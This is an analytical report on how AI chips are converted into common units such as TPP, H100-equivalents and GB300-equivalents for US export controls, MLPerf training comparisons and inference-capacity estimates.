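An exporter has to know whether a chip needs a license before shipping it, so everyone who applies a legal unit to the same datasheet must get the same result. The first version of the controls, in October 2022, didn't ensure this because it multiplied bits by "TOPS", trillions of operations per second, without defining an operation. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition either. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with TPP. It had considered writing a practical guide to the old formula, but decided that a simpler one was better.

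Weighting operations by bit length lets one threshold cover every format. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, just under the A100's 4,992, and a chip can reach it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. A limit on operations alone would need a separate number for each format, and a designer could avoid the strictest limit by slowing down that format. Nvidia had other reasons for the GB300's design, but judged by INT8 alone, the chip would have a TPP of about 2,700, which is below the threshold.

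Chip designers have exploited gaps in the rules before. The 2022 version covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100. Epoch AI estimates that the two made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI-chip revenue until the US banned them in October 2023. The current definition doesn't consider link speed.

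The export controls also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's advanced silicon. For data-center chips, the strictest controls start at a TPP of 1,600 if the density is at least 5.92, and a lighter tier covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6. A designer who reduced a chip's TPP to 4,799 would need about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon to avoid both tiers, compared with 814 in the H100.

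A unit used for research doesn't need these defenses. Chipmakers have no reason to redesign a chip to lower its score in a sales database, and an analyst can use measured speeds, interviews or a guess at the share of 4-bit work, then revise the total when better evidence arrives. But the analyst needs a ratio that is right on average, while a regulator can accept a theoretical maximum that no workload reaches, provided it ranks chips sensibly around the threshold.

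Legal units also go out of date. Before 2006, US export controls on computers used a measure called composite theoretical performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that several government departments judged that it no longer reflected advances in computer architecture, because it equated cheap off-the-shelf machines with specialized high-end ones.

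### Quotas and licenses

TPP began as a test for single chips but has also become a unit for adding up shipments. The regulations require applicants for AI-chip licenses to state the total TPP of each item they want to export, according to a copy on CustomsMobile that the site last checked in August 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, written to regulate the global spread of advanced AI models and large chip clusters, went furthest. It gave most countries, apart from close US allies and those under arms embargoes, a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. Dividing by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives 49,900, so officials and the press described the limit as 50,000 H100s. The bureau's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allows each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

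Converting the quota into H100s hides a difference between chips. With 790 million TPP, a country could buy 19,750 GB200s, which together match the 8-bit speed of 49,900 H100s, or about 13,200 GB300s, which match only 33,300. Each GB300 uses more of the quota because its 4-bit speed counts whether or not the buyer can use it.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it. The country allocations never took effect. An interim rule in force since November 19, 2026 restores earlier license requirements for three groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, so the controls now cover compute that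 Chinese companies rent abroad as well as chips they buy.

The Commerce Department used a different unit in November 2025, when it authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The announcement gave no method for converting other chips to GB300s. By TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, or 52,500 GB200s. By 8-bit speed, they equal 88,400 H100s, or 35,000 GB200s. A company that bought chips other than GB300s could therefore get about 50% more of them under one method than under the other.

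In December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit excludes chips that are under the TPP limit but have fast memory, which makes them valuable for inference.

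Both named chips qualify, though the MI325X's TPP of 20,920, the same as the MI300X's, is less than half a percent under the limit. The GB200 exceeds both limits.

The choice of format can determine whether a chip meets the rule's performance limits. The B30A, a chip Nvidia hoped to sell in China, has roughly half the performance of a B300 and exceeds them only because of its 4-bit arithmetic. Half the TPP of a standalone B300 is about 27,000 at 4 bits, which is over the limit, but only 18,000 at 8 bits. The B30A's bandwidth, about 4,000 gigabytes per second, would be within the limit. The rule also requires a chip to be on sale in the US already, and Nvidia designed the B30A for China.

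The January rule also caps an exporter's shipments of a product to China at half of its US shipments of the same product. The rule's introduction states the cap in units shipped and the regulation states it in total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single product because every unit has the same TPP. A datasheet is no longer enough for these exports, because an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' TPP, bandwidth and other specifications.

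The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Both figures are unconverted chip counts. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would equal 879,000 H100e, and if all were MI325Xs, 1.16 million. The total would be lower if the approvals included weaker models such as the H20.

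CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, although the US had approved them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company did not explain why or say whether the halt is permanent.

### How the Institute for Progress compares exports

The Institute for Progress first used TPP by itself, in its analysis of the B30A. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. In its H200 analysis, it replaced that single figure with a range of 21 to 49 times. The low end counts Blackwell chips by their 8-bit speed and the high end by their 4-bit speed. The institute made the change because TPP treats operations in different formats as directly comparable, and for many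 workloads they are not. This problem mattered less for the B30A, which has the same 4-bit hardware as the B300.

Its new unit is a B300 running at 8 bits. An H200 counts as 0.44 units. If developers can make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, a B300 counts as three units while an H200 still counts as 0.44, so an H200 is then worth only 0.15 of a B300.

The institute then asks what it would cost to match a B300 cluster with H200s, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and rents for $41.24, while an H200 server performs 16 petaFLOP/s and rents for $22.58. Matching one B300 server therefore takes 2.25 H200 servers, which raises each part of the cluster's cost by a different amount.

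| Cost | Share of B300 cluster's cost | Multiplier with H200s | Cost with H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.23 | 87% |
| Network between servers | 19% | 2.25 | 43% |
| Energy | 10% | 1.52 | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 145% |

The institute also allows for extra layers of network switches in the larger cluster and puts the added cost at about 50%. A dollar spent on H200s therefore buys roughly 70% as much training capacity as a dollar spent on B300s when both run at 8 bits, and about 20% as much when the B300s run at 4 bits. These figures assume that rental prices track purchase prices.

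For inference, the institute compares memory bandwidth per dollar of rent, and the gap almost disappears. The H200 server offers 1.70 terabytes per second per dollar and the B300 server 1.55. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold inference advantage for the GB200 over the H200, but the institute reduces this to 1.7-fold per dollar. It divides by 2 because developers rarely use 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 on the assumption that H200s could work in larger interconnect groups than Nvidia now supports, and by 2.5 to adjust for price.

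The assumption about larger groups is the weakest of these, because Nvidia no longer appears to sell a Hopper system that joins more than eight chips. Experts told the institute that, with ordinary eight-chip servers, the H200 would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much for a typical large model at normal response speeds.

The institute estimates that unlimited H200 exports would shrink the US advantage in 2026-made compute to between 1.3 and 4.0 times at 8 bits, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if US developers used 4-bit arithmetic. Its comparable estimates for the B30A ranged from a fourfold US advantage to a slight Chinese lead. Moving from 8 to 4 bits multiplies the H200 estimates by about 1.6, while different assumptions about how many chips China would buy change them by a factor of three.

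## Converting by measured training speed

A conversion ratio can also come from timing chips on a real training job. The main public source of such timings is MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons. MLCommons released version 5.0 of the results in June 2025, 5.1 in November 2025, 6.0 in June 2026 and 6.1 in November 2026.

### How the benchmark works

Each MLPerf Training test fixes a model, a dataset and a target quality, and the score is the number of minutes a system takes to reach that quality. Companies run the tests on their own hardware and submit the times for peer review. MLCommons (2025) describes the tests as full system tests, so the times depend on memory, links and software as well as arithmetic speed. Entrants must use prescribed training settings in the closed division but can change them in the open division.

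The language-model tests are the most relevant to large AI fleets. One test trains Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. XPU.pub's *AMD Emerges to Challenge Nvidia on MLPerf Training* explains that the run is kept short by starting from a partly trained copy of the model. Another test fine-tunes the older Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The June 2026 round added DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

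### From minutes to a ratio

Two clusters that finish the same test have done the same job. A chip's speed is therefore inversely proportional to the chip-minutes the job took, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the minutes. The conversion ratio is

(reference time × reference chip count) ÷ (other time × other chip count)

NVIDIA (2025) gives times for the Llama 3.1 405B test on 512 H100s and 512 GB200s:

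1. The H100s took 269.12 minutes, or 137,789 chip-minutes.
2. The GB200s took 121.09 minutes, or 61,998 chip-minutes.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.22.

A GB200 counts as 2.22 H100e on this test, compared with 2.53 by peak 8-bit speed.

The formula accepts clusters of different sizes, but the ratio is reliable only when the sizes are similar. Larger clusters use a larger share of their capacity to exchange data, so the same job takes more chip-minutes. The DeepSeek-V3 times in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) show how large this effect can be.

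| Chips in cluster | GB200 (minutes) | GB300 (minutes) | GB200 chip-minutes | GB300 chip-minutes | GB200s per GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.4 | 33.4 | 12,656 | 8,558 | 1.48 |
| 512 | 27.6 | 17.5 | 14,137 | 8,969 | 1.58 |
| 2,048 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 16,065 | 11,336 | 1.42 |
| 4,096 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 17,957 | 12,665 | 1.42 |
| 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 27,361 | 16,556 | 1.65 |

In clusters of equal size, a GB300 trained 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as a GB200. An analyst who compared the cluster of 8,192 GB300s with the cluster of 256 GB200s would get a per-chip ratio of 0.76 and wrongly conclude that the newer chip is slower.

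The loss also varies between systems, so no standard correction exists. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin GPUs kept about 97% of their efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 when the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. In XPU.pub's analysis of the June 2025 round, 32 of AMD's MI300X GPUs were only about three times as fast as eight, an efficiency of about 75%.

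### Results for Nvidia and AMD chips

The table compares measured ratios with peak ones. The reference for the LoRA test is a November 2024 entry that took 27.93 minutes on eight H100s.

| Chip | Test | Round | Chips | Measured ratio (H100e) | Peak 8-bit ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Llama 2 70B LoRA | Nov 2024 | 8 | about 1.16 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | Llama 2 70B LoRA | June 2025 | 8 | 2.51 | 2.53 |
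| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | June 2025 | 512 | 2.22 | 2.53 |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B | Nov 2025 | 2,560 | about 3 | 2.53 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B | Nov 2025 | up to 512 | over 4 | 2.53 |
| MI300X | Llama 2 70B LoRA | June 2026 | 8 | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| B200 or GB200 | Llama 2 70B LoRA | June 2026 | 8 | 3.56 | 2.27 or 2.53 |
| MI355X | Llama 2 70B LoRA | June 2026 | 8 | 3.38 | 2.54 |
| GB300 | Llama 2 70B LoRA | June 2026 | 8 | 4.98 | 2.53 |

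The June 2026 ratios use Wccftech's times. Wccftech labels the eight-chip Blackwell entry a GB200, but it gives the same label to a 64-chip entry that the cloud company CoreWeave describes as standalone B200s, so the eight-chip entry might also have used B200s. Either way, the two chips differ in speed by only about 10%. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* lists the fastest June 2025 LoRA times as 2.019 minutes for 64 B200s and 1.598 minutes for 72 GB200s. By the formula, a GB200 is 12% faster than a B200, close to the 11% difference in their rated speeds.

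In June 2025, the GB200's measured ratios were close to its peak ratio of 2.53. Nvidia's results for two other kinds of model, an image generator and a graph neural network, were 2.64 and 2.25, so the four tests ranged from 2.2 to 2.6. A year later, measured ratios on the LoRA test were 30% to 100% above the peak ratios for every newer chip in the table.

AMD's older chips trained more slowly relative to the H100 than their peak speeds would suggest. The MI300X has 32% more peak 8-bit speed than the H100 but was slightly slower at fine-tuning. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that the MI325X matched the H200 on the same test, which makes it worth roughly 1.2 H100e, compared with 1.32 by peak speed. The MI355X did much better, coming within about 5% of the eight-chip Blackwell entries on both LoRA fine-tuning and training the small Llama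 3.1 8B from scratch.

The GB200 and GB300 have the same ratio when converted by peak 8-bit speed, but the GB300 was about 40% faster on LoRA and at least that much faster on DeepSeek-V3. TPP comes closer, with a gap of 50%, because it counts the GB300's 4-bit speed. But NVIDIA attributes the gain in the June 2026 round mainly to the GB300's larger memory and power budget, which TPP doesn't count.

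For Rubin, by contrast, the specifications overstate measured training speed. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin GPUs completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03, so a Rubin was worth 1.94 GB300s. On the other six tests it was worth 1.4 to 1.6. Rubin's advertised 4-bit training speed is 2.3 times the GB300's, and the provisional 8-bit ratio of 8.8 H100e would make it worth 3.5 GB300s. The measured ratio will probably rise, though it would have to rise a long way to reach 3.5. These test results were Rubin's first entries, and NVIDIA has since recorded faster, unverified times on three tests with newer software.

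### TPUs and chips without results

Google entered the TPU v6e, also called Trillium, in the June 2025 round of MLPerf Training, but only for training the image generator Stable Diffusion. InsideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) does not include Google among the 20 submitters to the November round. Google's June 2026 entry trained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia GPUs, according to its statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

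The most recent TPU results date from November 2026. Google (2026) published ten results from the TPU v7 and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. One is from a new reinforcement-learning test, in which a model writes code and learns from how well it performs. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 reports in *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) that 640 TPU v7s reached the test's target in 18.02 minutes.

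The closest comparison is with Rubin, for which Nvidia's summary of the round gives 10.44 minutes on this test with 1,024 GPUs. That is 10,691 chip-minutes, compared with 11,533 for the TPUs, so each TPU v7 did the work of 0.93 Rubin GPUs. By peak 8-bit speed, it would be worth only about 0.26. The comparison favors the TPU because the Rubin cluster was 60% larger and probably lost more efficiency. Much of the test also consists of generating text, for which arithmetic speed matters less than in pretraining. The 0.93 figure is therefore a poor basis for converting a fleet that mostly pretrains models.

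Google's other TPU generations have no usable results in the 2025 and 2026 rounds. The v4, v5e and v5p are absent, the v6e has results only for an image generator, and the eighth generation is not yet in general use. AMD has entries for its recent chips, but only on smaller models. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) lists two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and an image generator.

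Amazon and the Chinese chipmakers are not on the lists of submitters for June 2025, November 2025 or June 2026, so these results cannot be used to convert a fleet of Trainium2s or Huawei chips.

### Peak speed times utilization

For a chip with no benchmark result, an analyst can estimate training speed by multiplying its peak speed by the utilization that developers report. The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU):

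MFU = (tokens per second per chip × operations per token) ÷ peak throughput

The count of operations per token includes only those the model requires, so it excludes any calculations that developers have chips repeat to save memory. A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per token for each parameter in use: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameters should change.

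For example, in Nvidia's 2026 figures for training DeepSeek-V3, each GB300 chip processed 6,338 tokens per second and performed 1,648 trillion operations per second, or 260 billion operations per token. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb gives 222 billion operations. The rest are operations that the rule ignores. Dividing 1,648 trillion by the chip's peak 8-bit speed of 5,000 trillion operations per second gives an MFU of 33%.

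The conversion ratio is then

(other chip's peak × its MFU) ÷ (H100's peak × its MFU)

For the June 2025 GB200 results, Nvidia reports up to 1,960 trillion operations per second per GB200 on Llama 3.1 405B, or 39% of peak. If the 512-chip run reached that speed, the H100s, which were 2.22 times slower, ran at about 882 trillion, or 45% of their own peak. The measured ratio is lower than the peak ratio of 2.53 because the GB200 used a smaller share of its peak speed than the H100 did. Multiplying 2.53 by 39/45 gives the measured 2.2.

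For TPUs, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, report an MFU of up to 57.4%. They retrained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Google Cloud's TPUs. Suppose that a TPU v7 reaches the same utilization and that the percentage refers to 16-bit speed. The chip's effective speed is then 2,307 × 0.574, or 1,324 trillion operations per second. The number of H100e depends on how the H100s train:

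| H100's number format | H100's effective speed at 45% MFU (trillion operations per second) | TPU v7 ratio (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 882 | 1.5 |
| 16 bits | 441 | 3.0 |

The peak ratio of 2.33 lies between the two. To narrow this range, an analyst needs to know which format each developer uses, as well as the utilization figures.

A quoted MFU is easy to misread for the same reason. The GB200's 1,960 trillion operations per second are 39% of its 8-bit peak but 78% of its 16-bit peak. Multiplying an MFU based on the 16-bit peak by the 8-bit peak would overstate the chip's effective speed by a factor of two.

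MFU also depends on the model's size and shape. Olmo 3 7B is small, and the 57.4% is the best figure from a project Google ran to demonstrate its own software, so a much larger model could do worse on the same chips. As an example of the effect of shape, Google Cloud cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which splits part of its calculation into blocks 64 numbers wide. Recent TPUs work best with multiples of 256, so they pad the blocks with zeros and waste part of their capacity. A low MFU for this model on a TPU would reflect a design suited to GPUs, and the same chip could do much better on a model Google had designed for it.

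For this kind of comparison, Google Cloud recommends tokens per second per chip on a fixed model. This measure avoids having to choose a peak speed, but it requires running the same model on both chips. MFU is useful mainly when developers have published separate training reports for different models.

### Changes in software and number format

A chip's measured ratio can change while the hardware stays the same. NVIDIA (2025) reports that performance per Blackwell GPU on Llama 3.1 405B rose by 42% between June and November 2025. In November, 2,560 Blackwell GPUs were three times as fast as the same number of Hoppers, up from 2.2 times in June, when the comparison used 512 chips. The 1.9 million GB200s in the world at the end of 2025 equal 4.2 million H100e at the June ratio and 5.7 million at the November ratio. At the peak ratio, which did not change, they equal 4.8 million.

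Part of the increase came from a change in number format. Nvidia used its 4-bit format for every language-model test in November 2025, switching to 8 bits for the last few steps to improve accuracy. H100s have no 4-bit arithmetic, so the newer ratios compare Blackwell at 4 bits with Hopper at 8 or more. AMD's results show a similar effect. Its LoRA test ran 3.5 times as fast on the MI355X in 4 bits as on the MI300X in 8 bits. The MI355X's peak speed is 1.9 times the MI300X's when both chips use 8 bits, and 3.8 times when the MI355X uses 4.

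Unlike peak speed, MLPerf results partly reflect whether a number format harms the model. An entry in 4 bits has to reach the same quality as one in 8 bits, so a harmful format would slow training or prevent the run from finishing. The runs are short, though, and 4-bit arithmetic that works for ten minutes from a partly trained model might still cause trouble in a run of several months. Entrants also choose different formats. In June 2026, Dell trained in a mixture of 16 and 8 bits on Nvidia's chips, while Cisco used 16 and 4 bits on AMD's.

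The rest of the increase came from better software, which does not always favor the newer chip. After the June 2025 round, Nvidia retuned its LoRA code and gained 10% on the H200 and 8% on the GB200, so the ratio between them barely changed. But the table of results compares LoRA times from 2026 with an H100 time from 2024, so some of the newer chips' apparent lead comes from 19 months of software work that the H100 time does not include. The ratio is fair only if both chips run current software, but vendors have little reason to keep submitting results for chips they no longer promote.

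Software for new models can improve quickly. In three months, Nvidia raised the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 27%, from 1,298 trillion to 1,648 trillion operations per second, without changing the chip.

### Whether tuned results are realistic

Vendors tune their entries heavily, and the effect of tuning can be larger than the difference between chip generations. Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s in the open division and took 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up phase at the start of training cut this to 158 minutes, and processing less data in each step cut it to 50. The closed division doesn't allow such changes, but software quality can still vary a lot between entries.

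For Llama 3.1 8B in June 2026, Wccftech lists training times of 39.0 minutes for 32 chips labeled GB200 and 16.5 minutes for 64. Doubling the number of chips should at best halve the time, so the 32-chip system was probably less well tuned. Measured against these entries, a GB300 is worth 1.93 GB200s at 32 chips but 1.33 at 64.

How an operator runs a chip also affects its training speed. The benchmarking company Krai tested Isambard AI, a British public supercomputer built from GH200s, which pair a Hopper GPU with an Nvidia CPU. LoRA fine-tuning took 30% to 35% longer than on the same number of H200s, although the two chips count as the same number of H100e by peak speed. Krai found that the GH200s drew about 510 watts each and the H200s about 700, and concluded that this difference largely explained the gap.

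The usual reply to the objection about tuning is that a large laboratory can come close to a tuned result. A company that spends billions of dollars on chips can afford engineers to get the most out of them, and a 10% gain on a large fleet is worth far more than their salaries. Vendors also share much of their tuning work. Nvidia builds its optimizations into libraries that its customers use, and AMD reports that its partners' language-model results in June 2026 were within 6% of its own.

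This reply is persuasive when applied to a developer such as Google or OpenAI, but much less so for a university or a small cloud company. Even for the largest developers, it supports the ratio only if they could tune both chips equally well. A laboratory with years of experience on Nvidia GPUs might get less performance from its first AMD cluster than AMD's own engineers do.

Benchmark runs also leave out the failures that interrupt long training. Google Cloud recommends measuring goodput, the rate of computation that advances the model, after subtracting time lost to faulty hardware, stalled networks and restarts from saved copies. A two-minute DeepSeek-V3 test on 8,192 chips gives almost no information about these losses. If one type of chip fails more often than another, its ratio over a three-month run will be lower than its MLPerf ratio, however well its owner has tuned the software.

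## Converting by capacity to run models

A ratio based on inference compares how many tokens two chips can produce at a speed users will accept. It can differ from the ratio of the chips' peak speeds by a factor of ten, because memory and the links between chips limit inference more than they limit training.

### How memory caps token speed

When a single H100 runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, it must read all 70 GB from memory to generate one token. This takes 20.9 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip also performs about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, which take 0.07 milliseconds at peak 8-bit speed. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Memory bandwidth limits a single conversation to 48 tokens per second, and a chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth would have the same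 limit.

Operators use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, which means generating one token for each of many conversations every time the chip reads the parameters. With about 295 conversations in this example, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. But each conversation also needs its own memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the conversation, and the chip has to read it to generate each token.

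The model leaves 10 GB of memory for caches on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200. The H200 can therefore keep about seven times as many conversations in memory, although each chip counts as one H100-equivalent by peak speed.

Peak speed is a better guide to how fast a chip processes prompts, because the chip handles thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. When operators spread a model over several chips, the links between the chips affect both phases.

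### A model of both phases

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated inference speed from chip specifications with a simple rule:

time for a phase = max(operations ÷ arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The rule takes the larger of the two times because a chip can calculate and move data simultaneously. Epoch AI applied it to Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200s. The parameters take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. If the rack serves B requests at once, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the times are as follows.

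| Phase | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Data movement (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Generating the answers | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The rack spends the 868 milliseconds reading the parameters 1,000 times, once per token. This time is the same for one request or five hundred, so larger batches are more efficient. Operators can also use spare arithmetic capacity during generation to start on the next prompts. A cycle of B requests then takes the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. Memory is the limit below about 870 requests, and arithmetic is the limit above that. With 25,000-token prompts, the crossover falls to 130 requests because longer prompts take much more arithmetic.

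Epoch AI then fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of the similar Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The low bandwidth figure also accounts for the time chips spend exchanging data, which the model doesn't represent separately. These corrections cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

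Both figures include speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed when memory is the limit, but it does not speed up reading prompts.

AI agents shift the balance further toward memory. A coding agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. If the server has kept the cache, it processes only the new tokens, which avoids most of the arithmetic of reading the prompt, but the long history still takes up memory and bandwidth.

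### The Inference Performance Index

Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published on November 9, 2026, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI built it because inference performance can improve much more than arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

The index estimates each chip's capacity on a fixed set of agentic workloads and states it in GB300-equivalents. Such a score requires choosing a balance between throughput, the tokens per second that each chip produces, and output speed, the tokens per second that each request receives. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) summarizes the trade-off: raising concurrency, the number of requests each chip serves at once, usually raises throughput but slows each request.

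According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, although the GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same type of GPU. The table restates these results with the GB300 as the reference chip.

| Chip | Interconnect group | 8-bit speed (GB300 = 1) | Agentic inference (GB300-equivalents) |
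|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B300 | 8 | 0.90 | about 0.53 |
| H100 | 8 | 0.40 | about 0.04 |

The choice of score changes how much each type of chip seems to contribute to a mixed fleet. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and 10,000 GB300s. By 8-bit speed, the fleet is equivalent to 49,600 GB300s, and its actual GB300s supply 20% of the total. By the index, the fleet is equivalent to 14,000 GB300s, and its actual GB300s supply 71%.

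Together, the two results also imply that a B300 in a server of eight is worth about 13 H100s, so most of the 25-fold gap exists even without the larger group.

### What produces the gaps

A simplified calculation, separate from Li's, shows how a chip with 2.5 times the arithmetic speed can do 25 times the work. It considers only token generation and treats memory as the only limit. The model again takes up 500 GB. A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs a cache of about 4.5 GB, an estimate scaled up from Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6.

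Suppose the operator promises every user at least 50 tokens per second, so each step can last at most 20 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives a server of eight H100s a combined bandwidth of 26.8 terabytes per second, enough to read 536 GB in that time. The parameters take up 500 GB of this, leaving 36 GB for the caches of eight conversations. A GB300 rack can read 11,520 GB in the same time, which leaves 11,020 GB after the parameters, enough for about 2,450 conversations.

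The H100 server therefore uses 93% of its bandwidth for parameters, while the rack uses 4%. The next table repeats the calculation at three speeds and adds a server of eight B300s, assuming each B300 has the same memory as a GB300.

| Minimum speed per user (tokens per second) | H100, group of 8 | B300, group of 8 | GB300, group of 72 | H100s per GB300 | B300s per GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
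| 35 | 162 | 1,291 | 1,724 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,081 | 1,700 | 34 | 1.6 |
| 70 | none | 805 | 1,669 | no ratio | 2.1 |

The middle columns show tokens per second per chip. At 35 tokens per second per user, the H100 server runs out of memory capacity before bandwidth, because only 140 GB of its 640 GB is free for caches. At 70 tokens per second per user, it can't serve anyone, because reading the parameters alone takes too long.

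The index's ratios, 25 and 1.9, fall within the range of these results. The B300 beats the H100 mainly because its larger, faster memory leaves much more space and bandwidth for conversations after storing and reading the parameters. The 72-chip rack adds to this by spreading one copy of the parameters across nine times as many chips as a server.

The calculation understates the H100's capacity in two ways. Kimi K2.6 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a server handling few conversations doesn't read all 500 GB at every step. An operator can also spread the model over several H100 servers, though the chips must then exchange data over slower networks. Other factors favor the GB300. With 4-bit arithmetic, for example, it can read new prompts up to 7.6 times as fast as an H100 using 8-bit arithmetic.

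### Measured results on GPUs

SemiAnalysis reruns InferenceX, a public inference benchmark, every day. The benchmark's older tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. In August 2026 it added a test of coding agents, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe in *AgentX*. They recorded 393 of their own company's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced the content while preserving the pattern of reuse. The benchmark replays these sessions with varying numbers of simultaneous users.

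The sessions are very different from a short chat. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Servers could read most of the input from caches if they had space to store them.

One AgentX comparison isolates the effect of memory capacity. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 and nearly the same 8-bit speed. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server could hold caches for 43 million tokens, almost twice the B200 server's 22 million. While serving 384 sessions, the B300 server had 91% of the input it needed in GPU memory. The B200 server had only 73% with about half as many sessions, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

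The results also support a large gap between Hopper and Blackwell, although its size depends on the model. Quilici and colleagues report that the B300 at 4-bit precision delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A B300 costs more than an H100, so its advantage per chip is even larger. NVIDIA puts the GB300's output per megawatt on AgentX workloads at up to 15 times the H200's for DeepSeek V4 Pro and up to 80 times for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

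Kimi K3 is too big for a single Hopper server. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up about 1,400 GB, while a server of eight H200s has about 1,130 GB of memory. Operators must therefore spread the model over several servers joined by slower networks, so a large gap is unsurprising. Quilici and colleagues note that Hopper also needs specially tuned code for this model and that developers have not made it a priority. The ratio of 80 therefore reflects both the hardware's limits and a lack of interest in tuning code for it. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a 20-fold gain on a separate agent benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which is closer to the index.

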